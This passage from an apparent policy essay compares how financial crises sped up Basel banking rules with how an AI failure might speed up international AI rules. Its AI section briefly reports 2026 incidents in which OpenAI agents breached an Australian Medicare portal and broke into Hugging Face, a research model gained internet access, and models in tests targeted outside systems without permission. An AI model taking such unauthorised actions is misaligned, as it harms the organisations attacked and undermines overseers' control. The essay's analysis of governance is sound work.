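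The industry's weakness did not last long. In early 2009 many large banks depended on public money and could not credibly threaten anyone. About a year later they were lobbying for more time, arguing that higher requirements would make it harder to lend. City A.M.'s *Basel bank trading rules are delayed* reports a joint statement in which Geithner and the EU's commissioner for financial services, Michel Barnier, agreed to work towards a common date in 2011 for trading rules due at the end of 2010. Mondaq's *A little bit less and a bit longer* recounts warnings that many banks might be unable to function under the draft of Basel III. The July 2010 concessions came about 22 months after Lehman's collapse, which is a fair estimate of how long the banks' disadvantage lasted. In 2023 the surviving American banks were healthy, and they defeated that July's capital proposal.

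We can't tell from these cases whether speed depended on leaders' determination, the banking industry's weakness or the size of the losses. None of the cases had a strong industry and determined leaders, or a weak industry and indifferent leaders. A crisis large enough to bring twenty heads of government to Washington will also have ruined or embarrassed the banks. In 2023, governments contained the damage within days, so leaders had little reason to meet and most banks had nothing to apologise for. With six proposed causes and about as many cases, several combinations of causes fit equally well.

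Basel I comes closest to showing which explanation is best. Its draft became a final text in seven months, even though leaders had set no deadline and the failure behind it was almost six years old, by which time the policy window should have closed. Two powerful members had already settled their differences, and their banks wanted foreign rivals to face the same rules. Singer's account explains this case better than Birkland's or Kingdon's. The case also means that a quick final negotiation can come from either a public shock or a private bargain between the countries with the largest banks.

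## Whether rules made in a crisis are worse rules

Some scholars, including Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, think quick reform after a crisis is a mistake because the people writing the rules do not yet know what went wrong. Others, including John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, reply that reform that doesn't come quickly won't come at all. Their debate is mostly about two US laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of Enron and other companies that had falsified their accounts, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Romano also applies her argument to the Basel standards.

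### Romano's case against haste

Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), starts from the premise that legislators want to be re-elected. In a crisis the press and voters demand action, and a legislator can defend almost any action more easily than waiting. Nobody yet understands the causes, so Congress adopts proposals that their supporters have promoted for years, often as answers to other problems. Romano is describing what Kingdon calls a policy window, but views it less favorably.

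One of Romano's examples is the Sarbanes-Oxley rule that an outside auditor must vouch for a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud in its accounts. Congress copied the rule from a 1991 banking law. According to Romano, nobody examined whether it suited public companies of every size, and it proved expensive for small ones.

Such mistakes tend to last because a repeal has to get through both houses of Congress and past the president. Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from the auditor rule, and decades to repeal a 1933 law that separated commercial from investment banking. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano calls the whole pattern an "Iron Law" of US financial regulation. In *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2024), Romano describes the result as a ratchet, with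 each crisis adding rules to the existing ones.

Congress could in principle avoid the problem by leaving the details to agencies, which have more time to study them. Dodd-Frank called for about 400 agency rules, but the agencies could not keep up with the timetable. After four years, they had missed 45% of the deadlines and had not yet proposed 24% of the rules, according to *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass* in The Regulatory Review. Romano suspects that legislators delegate so much because they can take credit if a rule works and blame the agency if it fails.

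She accepts that the Basel Committee is better placed than Congress. Its members are experts, the press mostly ignores them, and even Basel III was phased in and observed over years. But she argues that the Basel accords made the 2008 crisis worse. Their low risk weights encouraged banks everywhere to hold mortgages, mortgage securities and government debt, so banks in many countries lost money on the same assets at the same time. A mistake in an international standard can endanger banks everywhere, rather than mainly those in one country. American banks began using Basel II's most advanced models only after the crisis, so for them this criticism applies mainly to the 1988 accord.

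Bargaining also leads to mistakes. Romano traces the July 2010 concession on three doubtful assets to a deal made under the 1988 accord. Japan wanted to count deferred tax assets as capital, the United States wanted to count mortgage servicing rights, and France and Germany wanted to count stakes in other financial firms. She sees no economic reason to treat the three alike.

### Expiry dates and permitted departures

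Romano's main remedy is a sunset clause, under which a law expires after five or six years unless the legislature passes it again. The law would set the criteria for judging it, such as whether banks had become safer and whether small firms were paying more for credit. Independent experts, appointed by Congress and the president, would then recommend renewal, revision or repeal. If congressional committees did nothing within a set period, the recommendation would go to a vote of the full chamber.

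The evidence for sunset clauses comes mostly from the American states, 35 of which adopted them for their agencies in the late 1970s. The few studies of the resulting reviews are mostly favourable but rely on qualitative judgments. States closed some minor agencies and improved others, but several gave up the reviews because they took too much of legislators' time. Romano also points to the US derivatives regulator, which Congress set up in 1974 with an expiry date and has never abolished. Traders kept inventing new derivatives, so the expiry date does not seem to have deterred them.

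In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014), she proposes letting countries depart from international standards with approval. A country that wanted to depart from a Basel rule would submit a forecast of the effect on financial stability. A committee of other regulators would approve the departure unless it found concrete evidence of added risk to the system. The committee would then monitor the results and could withdraw its approval. Over time, regulators would learn which rules work best.

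Some economists who are friendlier to Basel III share her worry about uniformity. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, welcome Basel III as an important step towards safety but object that it ignores how similar the largest banks have become.

### Coffee's reply

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, argues that a legislator who waits for better information will no longer have the votes to pass reform. He relies on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that small, organised groups usually beat large, scattered ones. Banks are few and have a lot at stake in each rule, while investors and taxpayers are many and each has little at stake. A disaster temporarily reverses the banks' advantage because it gives ambitious politicians a reason to organise an angry public. Once the anger fades, the industry recovers its advantage,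 and weak implementation, timid enforcement and partial repeal follow. Coffee calls this rise and fall in regulation the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

He thinks this problem is worst for systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure brings down others. Safer banks may lend less, so even the groups that normally speak for investors may take the banks' side. Gould and Van Loo (2025) likewise conclude that Congress passes too few laws to prevent financial crises. Firms bear the costs of prevention now, while the benefits are uncertain and come later, so often only a crisis overcomes the resistance.

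*The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) describes how regulation weakened after the crisis. Regulators never adopted the rules on bankers' pay that Dodd-Frank had required, and Congress raised the size at which a bank faces the closest regulation from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Coffee conceded that rushed laws can go too far and that $50 billion was probably too low, but he warned that $250 billion might be too high. Less than five years later, Silicon Valley Bank failed with about $200 billion in assets. His warning looks sound in hindsight, although slow supervision also contributed to the failure.

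Romano reports that Coffee objects to sunset clauses because he thinks financial firms would capture the review. This follows from his theory, since the review would come years after the public had lost interest. An expiry date also makes a law easier for the industry to get rid of, because it only has to block renewal instead of winning a vote for repeal. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, rejected automatic expiry for this reason. Romano would limit debate on the renewal vote so that a minority could not block it.

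In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) doubts that temporary laws have the benefits their supporters claim and thinks they harm the political process. In earlier work on taxes, which Romano cites, Kysar argued that interest groups have to lobby for each renewal, which favours whoever can afford to lobby longest.

Romano answers that the other side is organised too. Trade unions, public pension funds and lawyers who sue companies lobby all the time, and businesses often disagree among themselves, as large and small companies did over Sarbanes-Oxley. She also finds a contradiction in Coffee's position, because he says that agencies give in to the industry but also that they will repair bad rules without a sunset clause. If they do give in, she argues, a public review in Congress should be safer. Their disagreement over the auditor rule is mostly about what counts as a quick repair. Coffee points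 out that the audit regulator relaxed the rule for smaller companies in 2006, while Romano points out that Congress had to act before the smallest were exempt.

Evidence on who lobbies gives each of them some support. Better Markets (2021), an advocacy group, quotes a Berkeley study that credits the group with helping to defend new derivatives rules in court. So the industry did have organised opponents, although the study describes a small think tank facing several industry associations. *Lawyers as Lobbyists* finds that lawyers and others seeking influence met regulators frequently in the years after Dodd-Frank, often on matters that outsiders would struggle to follow. Coffee expects reforms to erode through this kind of lobbying.

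Taub (2014) proposes a compromise in *Regulating in the Light*. The law would stay in force, but Congress would have to hold "sunlight hearings" on it some years later, where the industry and the campaigners who had pushed for the law would both have to make their requests in public. Congress would still take a second look at the law, as Romano wants, but the industry would have no expiry date to wait for.

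### Both arguments against the Basel record

If haste made rules worse, the standards that took longest should have turned out best. They did not:

| Standard | First draft to final text | Main trouble later |
|---|---|---|
| Basel II | 5 years | Let banks with advanced models hold less capital shortly before a crisis |
| 2009 market-risk revisions | 21 months | Counted some risks twice and left banks wide choices in their models |
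| Basel III | 1 year | Assumed that depositors would leave more slowly than they did in 2023 |
| FRTB, 2016 text | 3 years 8 months | Committee had to correct it before it applied |

Four cases cannot settle the matter, and the standards that took longer may also have been harder to write. But Romano's own explanation supports the same conclusion. She blames the failure of the Basel accords on politics and on what she calls dynamic uncertainty, meaning that banks change their behaviour in response to a rule, which creates risks that rule-makers could not foresee. Taking more time to agree on a rule would not remove that uncertainty. Her case for reviewing rules afterwards is therefore stronger than her case against making them quickly.

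A sunset clause would have been dangerous in Basel, however. If the 2009 revisions had carried a limit of five or six years, they would have expired in July 2014 or July 2015, before the Committee finished the first text of their replacement. The Committee decides by consensus, so a single member could have blocked the renewal. Banks might then have gone back to the 1996 VaR formula, which had let them enter the crisis with too little capital.

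The Committee instead scheduled reviews of its rules without setting a date for the rules to expire, as it did for the leverage ratio and the trading book. The trading-book review shows the weakness of this method. The Committee rewrote the standard, but the largest jurisdictions kept the old rules because nothing forced them to adopt the new ones.

Governments also already depart from the standard without the tests Romano wants. Under her procedure, the European Commission would have had to forecast how its relief from the FRTB would affect financial stability, and let other regulators check the forecast, before granting that relief. This would be stricter than the current arrangement if governments accepted the verdict, which the Committee cannot enforce.

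Coffee's theory has held up less well in Europe than in America. In 2018 he thought the EU was well protected against a retreat from reform, because no single election could change its direction. Since then the EU has postponed its trading rules twice and softened them. But it has applied most of the rest of the final Basel III package since January 2025, while the United States has still not finished its rule.

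### What the 2022 evaluation found

In December 2022 the Basel Committee (2022) published its first overall assessment of the parts of Basel III already in force. *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* examines whether banks became more resilient, whether systemic risk fell, and whether the reforms harmed lending or raised the cost of capital. It relies mainly on the Committee's own data on individual banks. According to *Global Regulator & Central Bank News Roundup* (2022), the evaluation covers the period up to 2019.

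The Committee concluded that the reforms were an important cause of the increase in resilience. Market-based measures of systemic risk, which draw on data such as share prices, had also improved. Regulation Tomorrow (2022) reports that resilience rose more at the banks the reforms affected more. This is the most useful finding, because an economic recovery helps all banks and so cannot easily explain the gap. If heavily affected banks had raised their capital ratios by five percentage points, for example, and lightly affected ones by two, the three-point difference would be a rough estimate of the reforms' effect.

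Such an estimate could still be too high. The banks that Basel III affected most were often those with the least high-quality capital in 2010, and investors might have pushed them to raise more even without new rules.

The Committee found no substantial evidence that the reforms had reduced lending or raised banks' capital costs. This casts doubt on the banks' 2010 warning that reform would reduce output by 3%, though they had assumed a faster timetable. The Committee also found no redundant parts in the reforms, but it acknowledged that the rules had become more complex, as Romano's ratchet would predict.

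The Committee was judging its own work, and it compared Basel III with weaker rules. Nobody can observe the rules a slower negotiation would have produced. The evaluation therefore supports Coffee's claim that reform after a crisis is better than none, but provides little evidence on Romano's claim that a later reform would have been better still.

### The tests of 2020 and 2023

Banks came through 2020 well, but governments were supporting their borrowers. In *Evaluation of implemented Basel III standards*, a summary of its reviews, the Basel Committee reports signs that temporary cuts in capital requirements helped lending during the pandemic. It found little sign that the new accounting for expected losses had made the slump worse. The Committee considers this evidence not very conclusive, partly because of the government support.

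The 2023 bank failures are more awkward. At the end of 2022, large banks' average capital and liquidity ratios were above their pre-pandemic levels, according to the Basel Committee's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 31 December 2022*. Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse collapsed less than three months later. An average is a poor guide to the condition of the weakest banks, which are the ones that start a panic.

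Most of the American banks that failed in 2023 were exempt from much of Basel III, so Credit Suisse, which met its funding ratio, is better evidence against the standard. The concessions made in 2010 explain little of the standard's weakness, because they lowered the assumed withdrawals of retail deposits by only a few percentage points, far less than the share of deposits the failed banks lost.

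Risk can also move out of banks. US authorities restricted large banks' "leveraged loans" (loans to companies that already have a lot of debt) for private equity deals. According to the Cato Institute's *Handicapping Financial Reform*, other lenders then took over the business "dollar-for-dollar". Cato is a libertarian think tank and a critic of Dodd-Frank, and this is only one market. But the example shows a gap in the 2022 evaluation, which relied mainly on data from banks. When a risky loan moves from a bank to an investment fund, the bank looks safer in that data even if the financial system is no safer.

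Coffee gives the example of American banks that moved some derivatives trading to foreign subsidiaries that the US regulator considered outside its jurisdiction. More drafting time would not have prevented either shift, because a rule that covers only some firms or countries gives business a reason to move.

### Whether much changed at all

Two political scientists disagree about how much governments achieved after 2008. Drezner (2014), in *The System Worked*, asks whether international institutions kept the world economy open and prevented a depression. He looks at economic results, at the policies the institutions produced, and at whether the institutions adapted. His standard of comparison is the 1930s:

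| Four years after the crisis began | Great Depression | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| World industrial output | About a third lower | 10% higher |
| World trade | 25% lower | Over 5% higher |

In *The Status Quo Crisis*, Helleiner finds that the crisis left the way the world governs finance mostly unchanged. The dollar stayed dominant, regulation remained friendly to markets, and the Financial Stability Board strengthened the governance of standards only modestly. In 2010 he had considered the Board's creation the most important change of its kind, but in the book he calls it "a remarkably toothless organization" (quoted in a Boston Review essay on Drezner). He attributes the continuity to American power and policy choices, a weak Europe, and cautious governments in the large emerging economies.

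Much of this disagreement comes from applying different standards, since a government can prevent a depression and still leave the financial system largely unchanged. Stuenkel (2015), in *Book review*, objects that Drezner sets a very low standard by comparing the response with that of 1929, when hardly any institutions existed that could have contained the crisis.

Drezner and Helleiner also disagree about who contained the crisis. Both think the Federal Reserve's lending to foreign central banks was crucial. Drezner counts it as part of a coordinated international response, along with the G20's decision to triple the IMF's resources to $750 billion. Helleiner considers the lending far more important than anything the IMF or the G20 did, so he sees it as evidence of one national central bank's power. Drezner admits nobody can be sure what governments would have done without the G20's joint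 statements.

Drezner's account of Basel III is partly wrong. He writes, citing interviews with Committee officials, that the Committee did not substantively alter its draft despite fierce resistance from banks. But nearly all the changes of July 2010 made the rules easier to meet. His account is better supported on the capital numbers, where GHOS chose the stricter of the options under discussion, but he overstates the result by saying that Tier 1 requirements tripled. Including the buffer, Tier 1 requirements roughly doubled and the common equity requirement more than tripled.

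Drezner said Basel III would be an improvement "if implemented". Countries did implement its main capital rules, and the 2022 evaluation supports his claim about those. The later history of the trading rules looks more like Helleiner's account, in which the Board could report delays but not end them.

Some critics would find both yardsticks too generous. Taub cites the economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, who want banks to fund 20 to 30% of their assets with shareholders' money. Basel III's leverage ratio requires 3%.

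## Whether an AI failure would speed up international rules

If a banking crisis could push governments into common banking rules, an AI disaster might do the same for AI. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper published in March, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress may become possible only after such a disaster. They consider binding agreements close to impossible now because the United States and China each put national advantage first, and many other countries care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. International institutions also have little enforcement power, and regulators know much less than the companies they would regulate.

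They think a crisis could change this because it leaves less time for decisions, weakens those who would normally block an agreement and makes doing nothing look harmful. The opportunity would be short. They want governments to prepare for a crisis, though they do not hope for one or promise that it would produce good rules.

### How well the four conditions describe 2008

Wilkinson and colleagues compare the financial crisis with the WannaCry malware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic. They conclude that the response to the financial crisis succeeded because four conditions held at the same time: the harm fell on all the major powers alike, officials understood the causes, suitable institutions already existed, and a few people had enough authority to decide quickly.

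Each condition fits 2008 only in part. The harm was less evenly spread than the conditions suggest, and the causes were not obvious at first. The Financial Stability Forum took six months to diagnose them, and the Basel Committee had to widen its planned capital charge for default risk.

Bank supervisors could act before they fully understood the crisis because capital absorbs losses whether they come from mortgages, fraud or bad trades. AI policy has no single remedy that covers so many kinds of failure. A limit on the size of new models would not stop criminals from misusing an existing one, and tighter controls on testing would do nothing about an autonomous weapon that picks the wrong target. AI negotiators may therefore need to know the cause of a failure more precisely than bank supervisors did.

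The paper lists the G20 among the institutions that already existed, but the leaders' summits that set the deadlines were new. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that the crisis turned the G20 into the premier economic forum and led to the creation of the FSB. Governments therefore needed only bodies they could upgrade within months for political direction, but they relied on the 34-year-old Basel Committee for the rules themselves.

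Authority was more concentrated in the financial rescues than in the rulemaking. The Federal Reserve could lend dollars to foreign central banks without a vote in Congress, but the Basel Committee had to reach a consensus, and GHOS took two years to agree on the main numbers. An AI emergency could follow the same pattern, with officials shutting down a dangerous system in hours and then negotiating for years over how to prevent the next failure.

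The paper also judges the financial reforms mainly by what governments agreed to. A footnote lists the United States among the countries that follow Basel III. That is true of the main capital requirements of 2010 but not of the parts completed later.

The paper concludes that economic crises that hit every major power offer the best prospects for comprehensive rules, but that responses to narrow technical crises may be easier to coordinate because experts can settle matters among themselves. Its example of a narrow crisis is WannaCry, where the main results were national, such as a more central role for Britain's cyber security agency. Experts may also cooperate quickly after a narrow AI failure without governments agreeing on any new international rule.

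### Whom an AI failure would hurt

Four invented failures show how much could depend on the type of accident:

| Failure | Who suffers | How hard it is to establish the cause | Who could act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI supplier to many banks breaks down for a week | Banks and customers in several large economies | Fairly easy | Financial regulators |
| Criminals use a model to attack hospitals | Countries with poorly protected hospitals | Hard, because the criminals hide their methods | National cyber agencies |
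| A developer loses control of a system in testing | Possibly one company, possibly many countries | Depends on the developer's records | The developer |
| An autonomous weapon hits the wrong target | Two rival states | Hard, because each blames the other | The two governments |

The breakdown at a shared supplier most resembles the 2008 crisis. The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, has told financial firms and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). Even this failure would not hurt everyone equally. A breakdown at an American supplier would probably do much less damage to Chinese banks, which can use Chinese models.

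Bailey has also warned that the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). Harm that crosses borders does not necessarily affect countries equally, and even widely shared harm may not be enough to speed up international rules. During the pandemic, governments competed for vaccines and argued over who was to blame.

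Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis is less likely to lead to agreement if people can blame one actor. That could easily happen with AI, because most advanced systems have a known developer in a known country. But the financial crisis also began in one country, in the US mortgage market, and other governments still joined the United States in writing new rules. Blame may matter less when the country at fault also wants reform.

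### Whether anyone could establish the cause

When a bank fails, supervisors can examine its accounts, and they and their foreign colleagues share terms with written definitions, such as "default" and "Tier 1 capital". After an AI system fails, most of the evidence belongs to the developer, and terms such as "loss of control" can mean different things to different governments.

How quickly outsiders can investigate an AI failure depends heavily on when the company tells them about it and whether it gives them access, as two incidents from 2026 show. In June, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September. In July, OpenAI agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing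 AI models, and the independent evaluator METR published an investigation in August.

People can also agree on the facts but disagree about what they mean. One official may blame the Hugging Face break-in on one company's poor safeguards, while another sees it as a sign of what capable agents will do anywhere. The first official would want to punish the company, and only the second would have much reason to ask for an international rule.

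The problem gets worse if a government is involved. Investigators attributed WannaCry to a group linked to North Korea, but such findings depend partly on secret intelligence that other countries may not accept. After a serious AI failure in China or the United States, the two governments would have reason to doubt each other's accounts and to refuse inspectors.

### Which body could act, and what it could start from

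AI policy has no equivalent of the Basel Committee, whose members ran the agencies that would apply a new standard at home. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can exchange views. Several countries have AI safety or security institutes, which test advanced models and cooperate with one another. Wilkinson and colleagues consider these institutes strong candidates for a larger role, but the institutes currently mostly do research and give advice.

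Many governments would have nobody to apply an AI standard. Bailey told the G20 that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, according to a Reuters report by Seers. They would have to create an agency or give an existing one new powers, which usually takes legislation. An informal agreement on AI could therefore take effect as slowly as a treaty, even if negotiators finished it quickly.

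Financial regulators are better prepared for AI failures in finance. They already supervise how banks manage outside suppliers, so they could, for example, require a bank to show that it can keep operating without its AI supplier. But they generally have no authority over how a developer trains or releases a model.

Negotiators would already have texts to work from. The EU has its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, and developers can describe their safeguards under a reporting framework from the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. Most existing texts deal with transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and few limit what a developer may build. They resemble the Forum's principles on bankers' pay more than a capital requirement with a formula and a number.

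### Whether the companies would be as weak as the banks were

Large banks were unusually easy for governments to regulate after Lehman failed. AI developers differ from them in several ways, though not all of the differences make regulation harder:

| | Large banks in 2008 | Leading AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | Licence from a supervisor | Usually none needed to train a model |
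| Official access to records | Supervisors could inspect the books | Mostly voluntary agreements |
| Dependence on governments | Central bank loans and, for many, public capital | Mostly private investors and customers |
| Common measure of safety | Capital ratio, since 1988 | None |
| Home countries | Many | Mainly the United States and China |
| Time needed to comply | Years to raise capital and build systems | Days or months for many possible measures |

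The companies also have far more money than their regulators. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest cloud computing companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, or about $1.4 billion a day. One day's investment would exceed the €1 billion the EU set aside for enforcing and implementing the whole AI Act. Banks outspent their supervisors too, but the supervisors had a legal right to inspect them. Most AI regulators lack this right, which may be a bigger difference from banking than the gap in money.

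Before the crisis, banks had lent to one another and held similar assets, so they weakened together. AI developers compete for the same customers, so an accident at one may help its rivals. The whole industry would probably suffer only if the public blamed the technology rather than the company.

OpenAI was still invited to high-level meetings after the Hugging Face break-in. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) lists its chief executive, Sam Altman, among the guests at a meeting of G20 technology ministers that opened on 1 September. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, was also there, and Elon Musk was to take part by video.

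A fall in the value of AI companies would weaken them more quickly. The FSB discussed the rapid growth of debt funding AI investment at its meeting of 16–17 November, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). If the companies earned less than investors expect, some borrowers might not be able to repay.

A crash of this kind could meet all four Chatham House conditions. It could hurt most large economies, its causes would be visible in company accounts, and central banks and finance ministries would know how to respond. But because it would be a financial crisis, the resulting rules would probably cover lending and borrowing rather than the safety of AI models.

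### Why rules could come faster than after Lehman

Very few governments would have to agree on international AI rules. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so a deal between those two governments could cover much of the industry before anyone else signed. There is a precedent in Basel I, which moved quickly once the United States and Britain had settled their differences.

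The American position could also change quickly. In calm times, a government can regulate its own companies or leave them alone regardless of what other countries do. After a disaster, voters might demand strict limits on American developers, which would complain that Chinese competitors had none. If Singer is right about Basel I, officials facing both pressures would seek an international rule. American reluctance before a disaster is therefore weak evidence of how the government would act after one.

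AI companies could also comply sooner than banks did. Banks needed years to build up capital and get new risk models approved, whereas a developer can stop a training run or disconnect a model from the internet within hours. If governments agreed on such measures, they would not need a timetable like Basel III's. Rules that require new testing methods or secure data centres would take longer to meet.

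A weaker reason to expect speed is that AI rules would not force anyone to raise capital in a recession, which was the main economic argument for phasing in Basel III. But AI investment is now important enough to create a similar problem. The Financial Stability Board (2026) warned in its August press release that borrowing in the stock market was interacting with high valuations and optimism about AI, and could make a fall in prices worse. If a halt in AI development threatened to set off such a fall, finance ministers would have a reason to ask for delay.

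### Why they could come more slowly, or not at all

The governments that negotiated Basel III competed for banking business. The United States and China are also competing for military power, and both regard AI as essential to it, so each takes a greater risk by trusting the other.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival will secretly break a capital rule and win $1 billion of banking business from it. The expected loss is $200 million, which the government may accept in exchange for a safer financial system. Now suppose it thinks that secretly breaking a limit on AI would give the rival an advantage worth $1 trillion. For the expected loss to stay within $200 million, the chance of cheating must be no higher than 0.02%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an AI agreement would need much stricter inspection than a banking one.

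Inspection is also the requirement that China and the United States are least willing to accept. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China cannot agree to let outsiders examine confidential training processes or model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which anyone would need to copy it. The United States has little incentive to bind its companies internationally when it could regulate them at home. Banks, by contrast, were already publishing audited accounts before the 2008 crisis.

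Unlike the collapse of Lehman Brothers, an AI failure can also reveal a capability that governments want. Any intelligence service would be interested in a system that breaks into well-protected computers. Governments may respond by keeping such systems to themselves. Seers notes that the US administration tightly controlled the release of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, and at one point restricted it to US nationals. These restrictions may have reduced the risk of misuse, but they were not rules shared with other countries.

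Rivals can still agree on some things after a scare. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and governments on both sides of the Cold War accepted two conventions soon after Chernobyl. Neither the hotline nor the conventions limited what a country could build. By analogy, a quick AI agreement is more likely to cover warnings about dangerous incidents than limits on models.

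### What followed the incidents of 2026

The months since the Hugging Face break-in in July give the Chatham House argument a partial test:

| Date in 2026 | Level | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Company | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 31 August | International | FSB publishes its chair's warning on frontier AI |
| 31 August – 1 September | International | G20 finance ministers and central bank governors meet |
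| 2 September | International | G20 technology ministers agree on principles |
| 20 September – 1 October | Company | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models |
| 4 October | Government | US president announces an AI task force |
| 16 November | Government | California sues OpenAI |
| 16–17 November | International | FSB makes AI a priority for 2027 |
| 14–15 December | International | G20 leaders due to meet in Miami |

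OpenAI acted within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, though not always because of it. In *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), Axios reported the August pause. OpenAI was dealing with several incidents by then, so the break-in may not have been the only reason. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the September pause followed a different incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access. The pauses support the view that developers can stop work quickly, but OpenAI also decided for itself when to start again.

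Among the government responses, California's lawsuit has the clearest link to the break-in. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Australia was planning tougher AI rules by November, but the Medicare breach prompted those. The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) covers the American task force, which has a general mandate on advanced AI and is hard to attribute to any single incident.

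The most direct international reaction was Bailey's letter to the G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* dates it to 28 August, three days before publication, and notes that his two previous letters focused on other subjects. Bailey (2026) warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber attacks and undermine confidence across financial markets. He asked governments to support the safe release of models "on a global basis".

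The Hugging Face break-in probably contributed to the FSB's letter, but the FSB had other reasons to issue a warning. Martin connects the letter to tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute in which models targeted outside systems without permission. Seers mentions both the break-in and the restricted release of Mythos. Security agencies were also warning that AI would help attackers find software flaws faster than companies could repair them.

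The warning did not contain a rule or a date. The FSB said it was considering what it could do within its mandate, which covers financial stability rather than the release of AI models. The Forum could pass its 2008 recommendations to the Basel Committee, but Bailey had no comparable committee for AI.

The FSB finished a text on AI soon after the break-in, but not because of it. Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, wrote again before the ministers' October meeting in Bangkok. The reports he introduced included sound practices for financial firms that use AI, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026). The US presidency of the G20 had requested them, and the FSB had already consulted the public on a draft. Lai (2026), in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, counts twelve practices. They help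 a bank manage its own use of AI but do not bind developers.

The G20's technology ministers also agreed quickly, but on promoting new technology rather than regulating it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) describes principles that call on countries to invest in research, help bring new technology to market and enable its trusted use. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) presents them as a way to speed up innovation, investment and growth. Before the meeting, a White House official said the United States would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, while Canada had signalled that it wanted more weight on public trust and safety. The principles placed little burden on AI companies, so, like the deferral of Basel III in 2020, they had few opponents with much to lose.

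None of this shows what would happen after a large failure, because the incidents of 2026 were small. The break-in at Hugging Face did not stop payments, close hospitals or cause a recession. Australia's prime minister said the direct effects of the Medicare breach were minor, though he called the incident unacceptable. The harm fell on a few organisations, so most governments could treat it as somebody else's problem. The incidents were weak focusing events by Birkland's criteria, and having several in one summer may have made the next one seem less unusual.

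As with the financial reforms, whether the response to the Hugging Face break-in looks slow depends on the comparison. About five months after the break-in, there is no international plan for AI developers. The break-in resembles the first bank losses of August 2007 more than Lehman's failure, and five months after those losses, the Financial Stability Forum was still working on its report. Five months after Lehman failed, governments had the Washington plan and drafts of tougher capital rules.

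AI rules are behind even by that more favorable comparison. The G7 had asked for that report, whereas in 2026 the country chairing the G20 opposed new oversight bodies.

G20 leaders will meet in Miami on 14–15 December, according to *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (Global Governance Media, 2026), which lists support for "super intelligence and digital innovation" among the summit's themes. *Finale in Miami* (Brozus, 2026), an analysis from a German policy institute, calls the US presidency "disruptive". *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said that Washington had hollowed out the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the American and Chinese presidents to meet. A private bargain between those two could do more for AI rules than a declaration by all the members, but both presidents would have to want limits on their own companies.

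## What can be prepared before an AI failure

The Basel Committee finished its new trading rules ten months after Lehman failed, partly because it had started drafting some of them years earlier. A comparable AI text would define its terms and assign each duty to someone in advance, leaving governments only a few choices to argue about in a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to start writing such texts now. They expect a serious AI failure to produce some kind of rules even if nobody has prepared, but warn that those rules may be badly designed.

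### Treaty texts and red lines

The Chatham House paper recommends "off-the-shelf" treaties. Governments would settle the scope, wording and main duties in advance, without signing anything. They would write the text in separate modules so that they could pick the ones that suited the crisis. Where possible, they would rely on existing bodies for enforcement. They could leave the hardest questions, such as who pays, until they were ready to approve the treaty.

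The main precedent for preparing in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. An American-led draft had existed for years without persuading governments to agree, but it saved time once they were willing. They were also amending an existing treaty, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, so they already had a place to negotiate.

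The December 2009 draft of Basel III left the capital percentages blank. AI rules could be drafted the same way before a failure. A draft on incident reporting could define an incident, name the agency that receives reports and list what a report must contain, but leave the reporting deadline blank. After a failure, governments would only have to choose the deadline, such as 24 or 72 hours.

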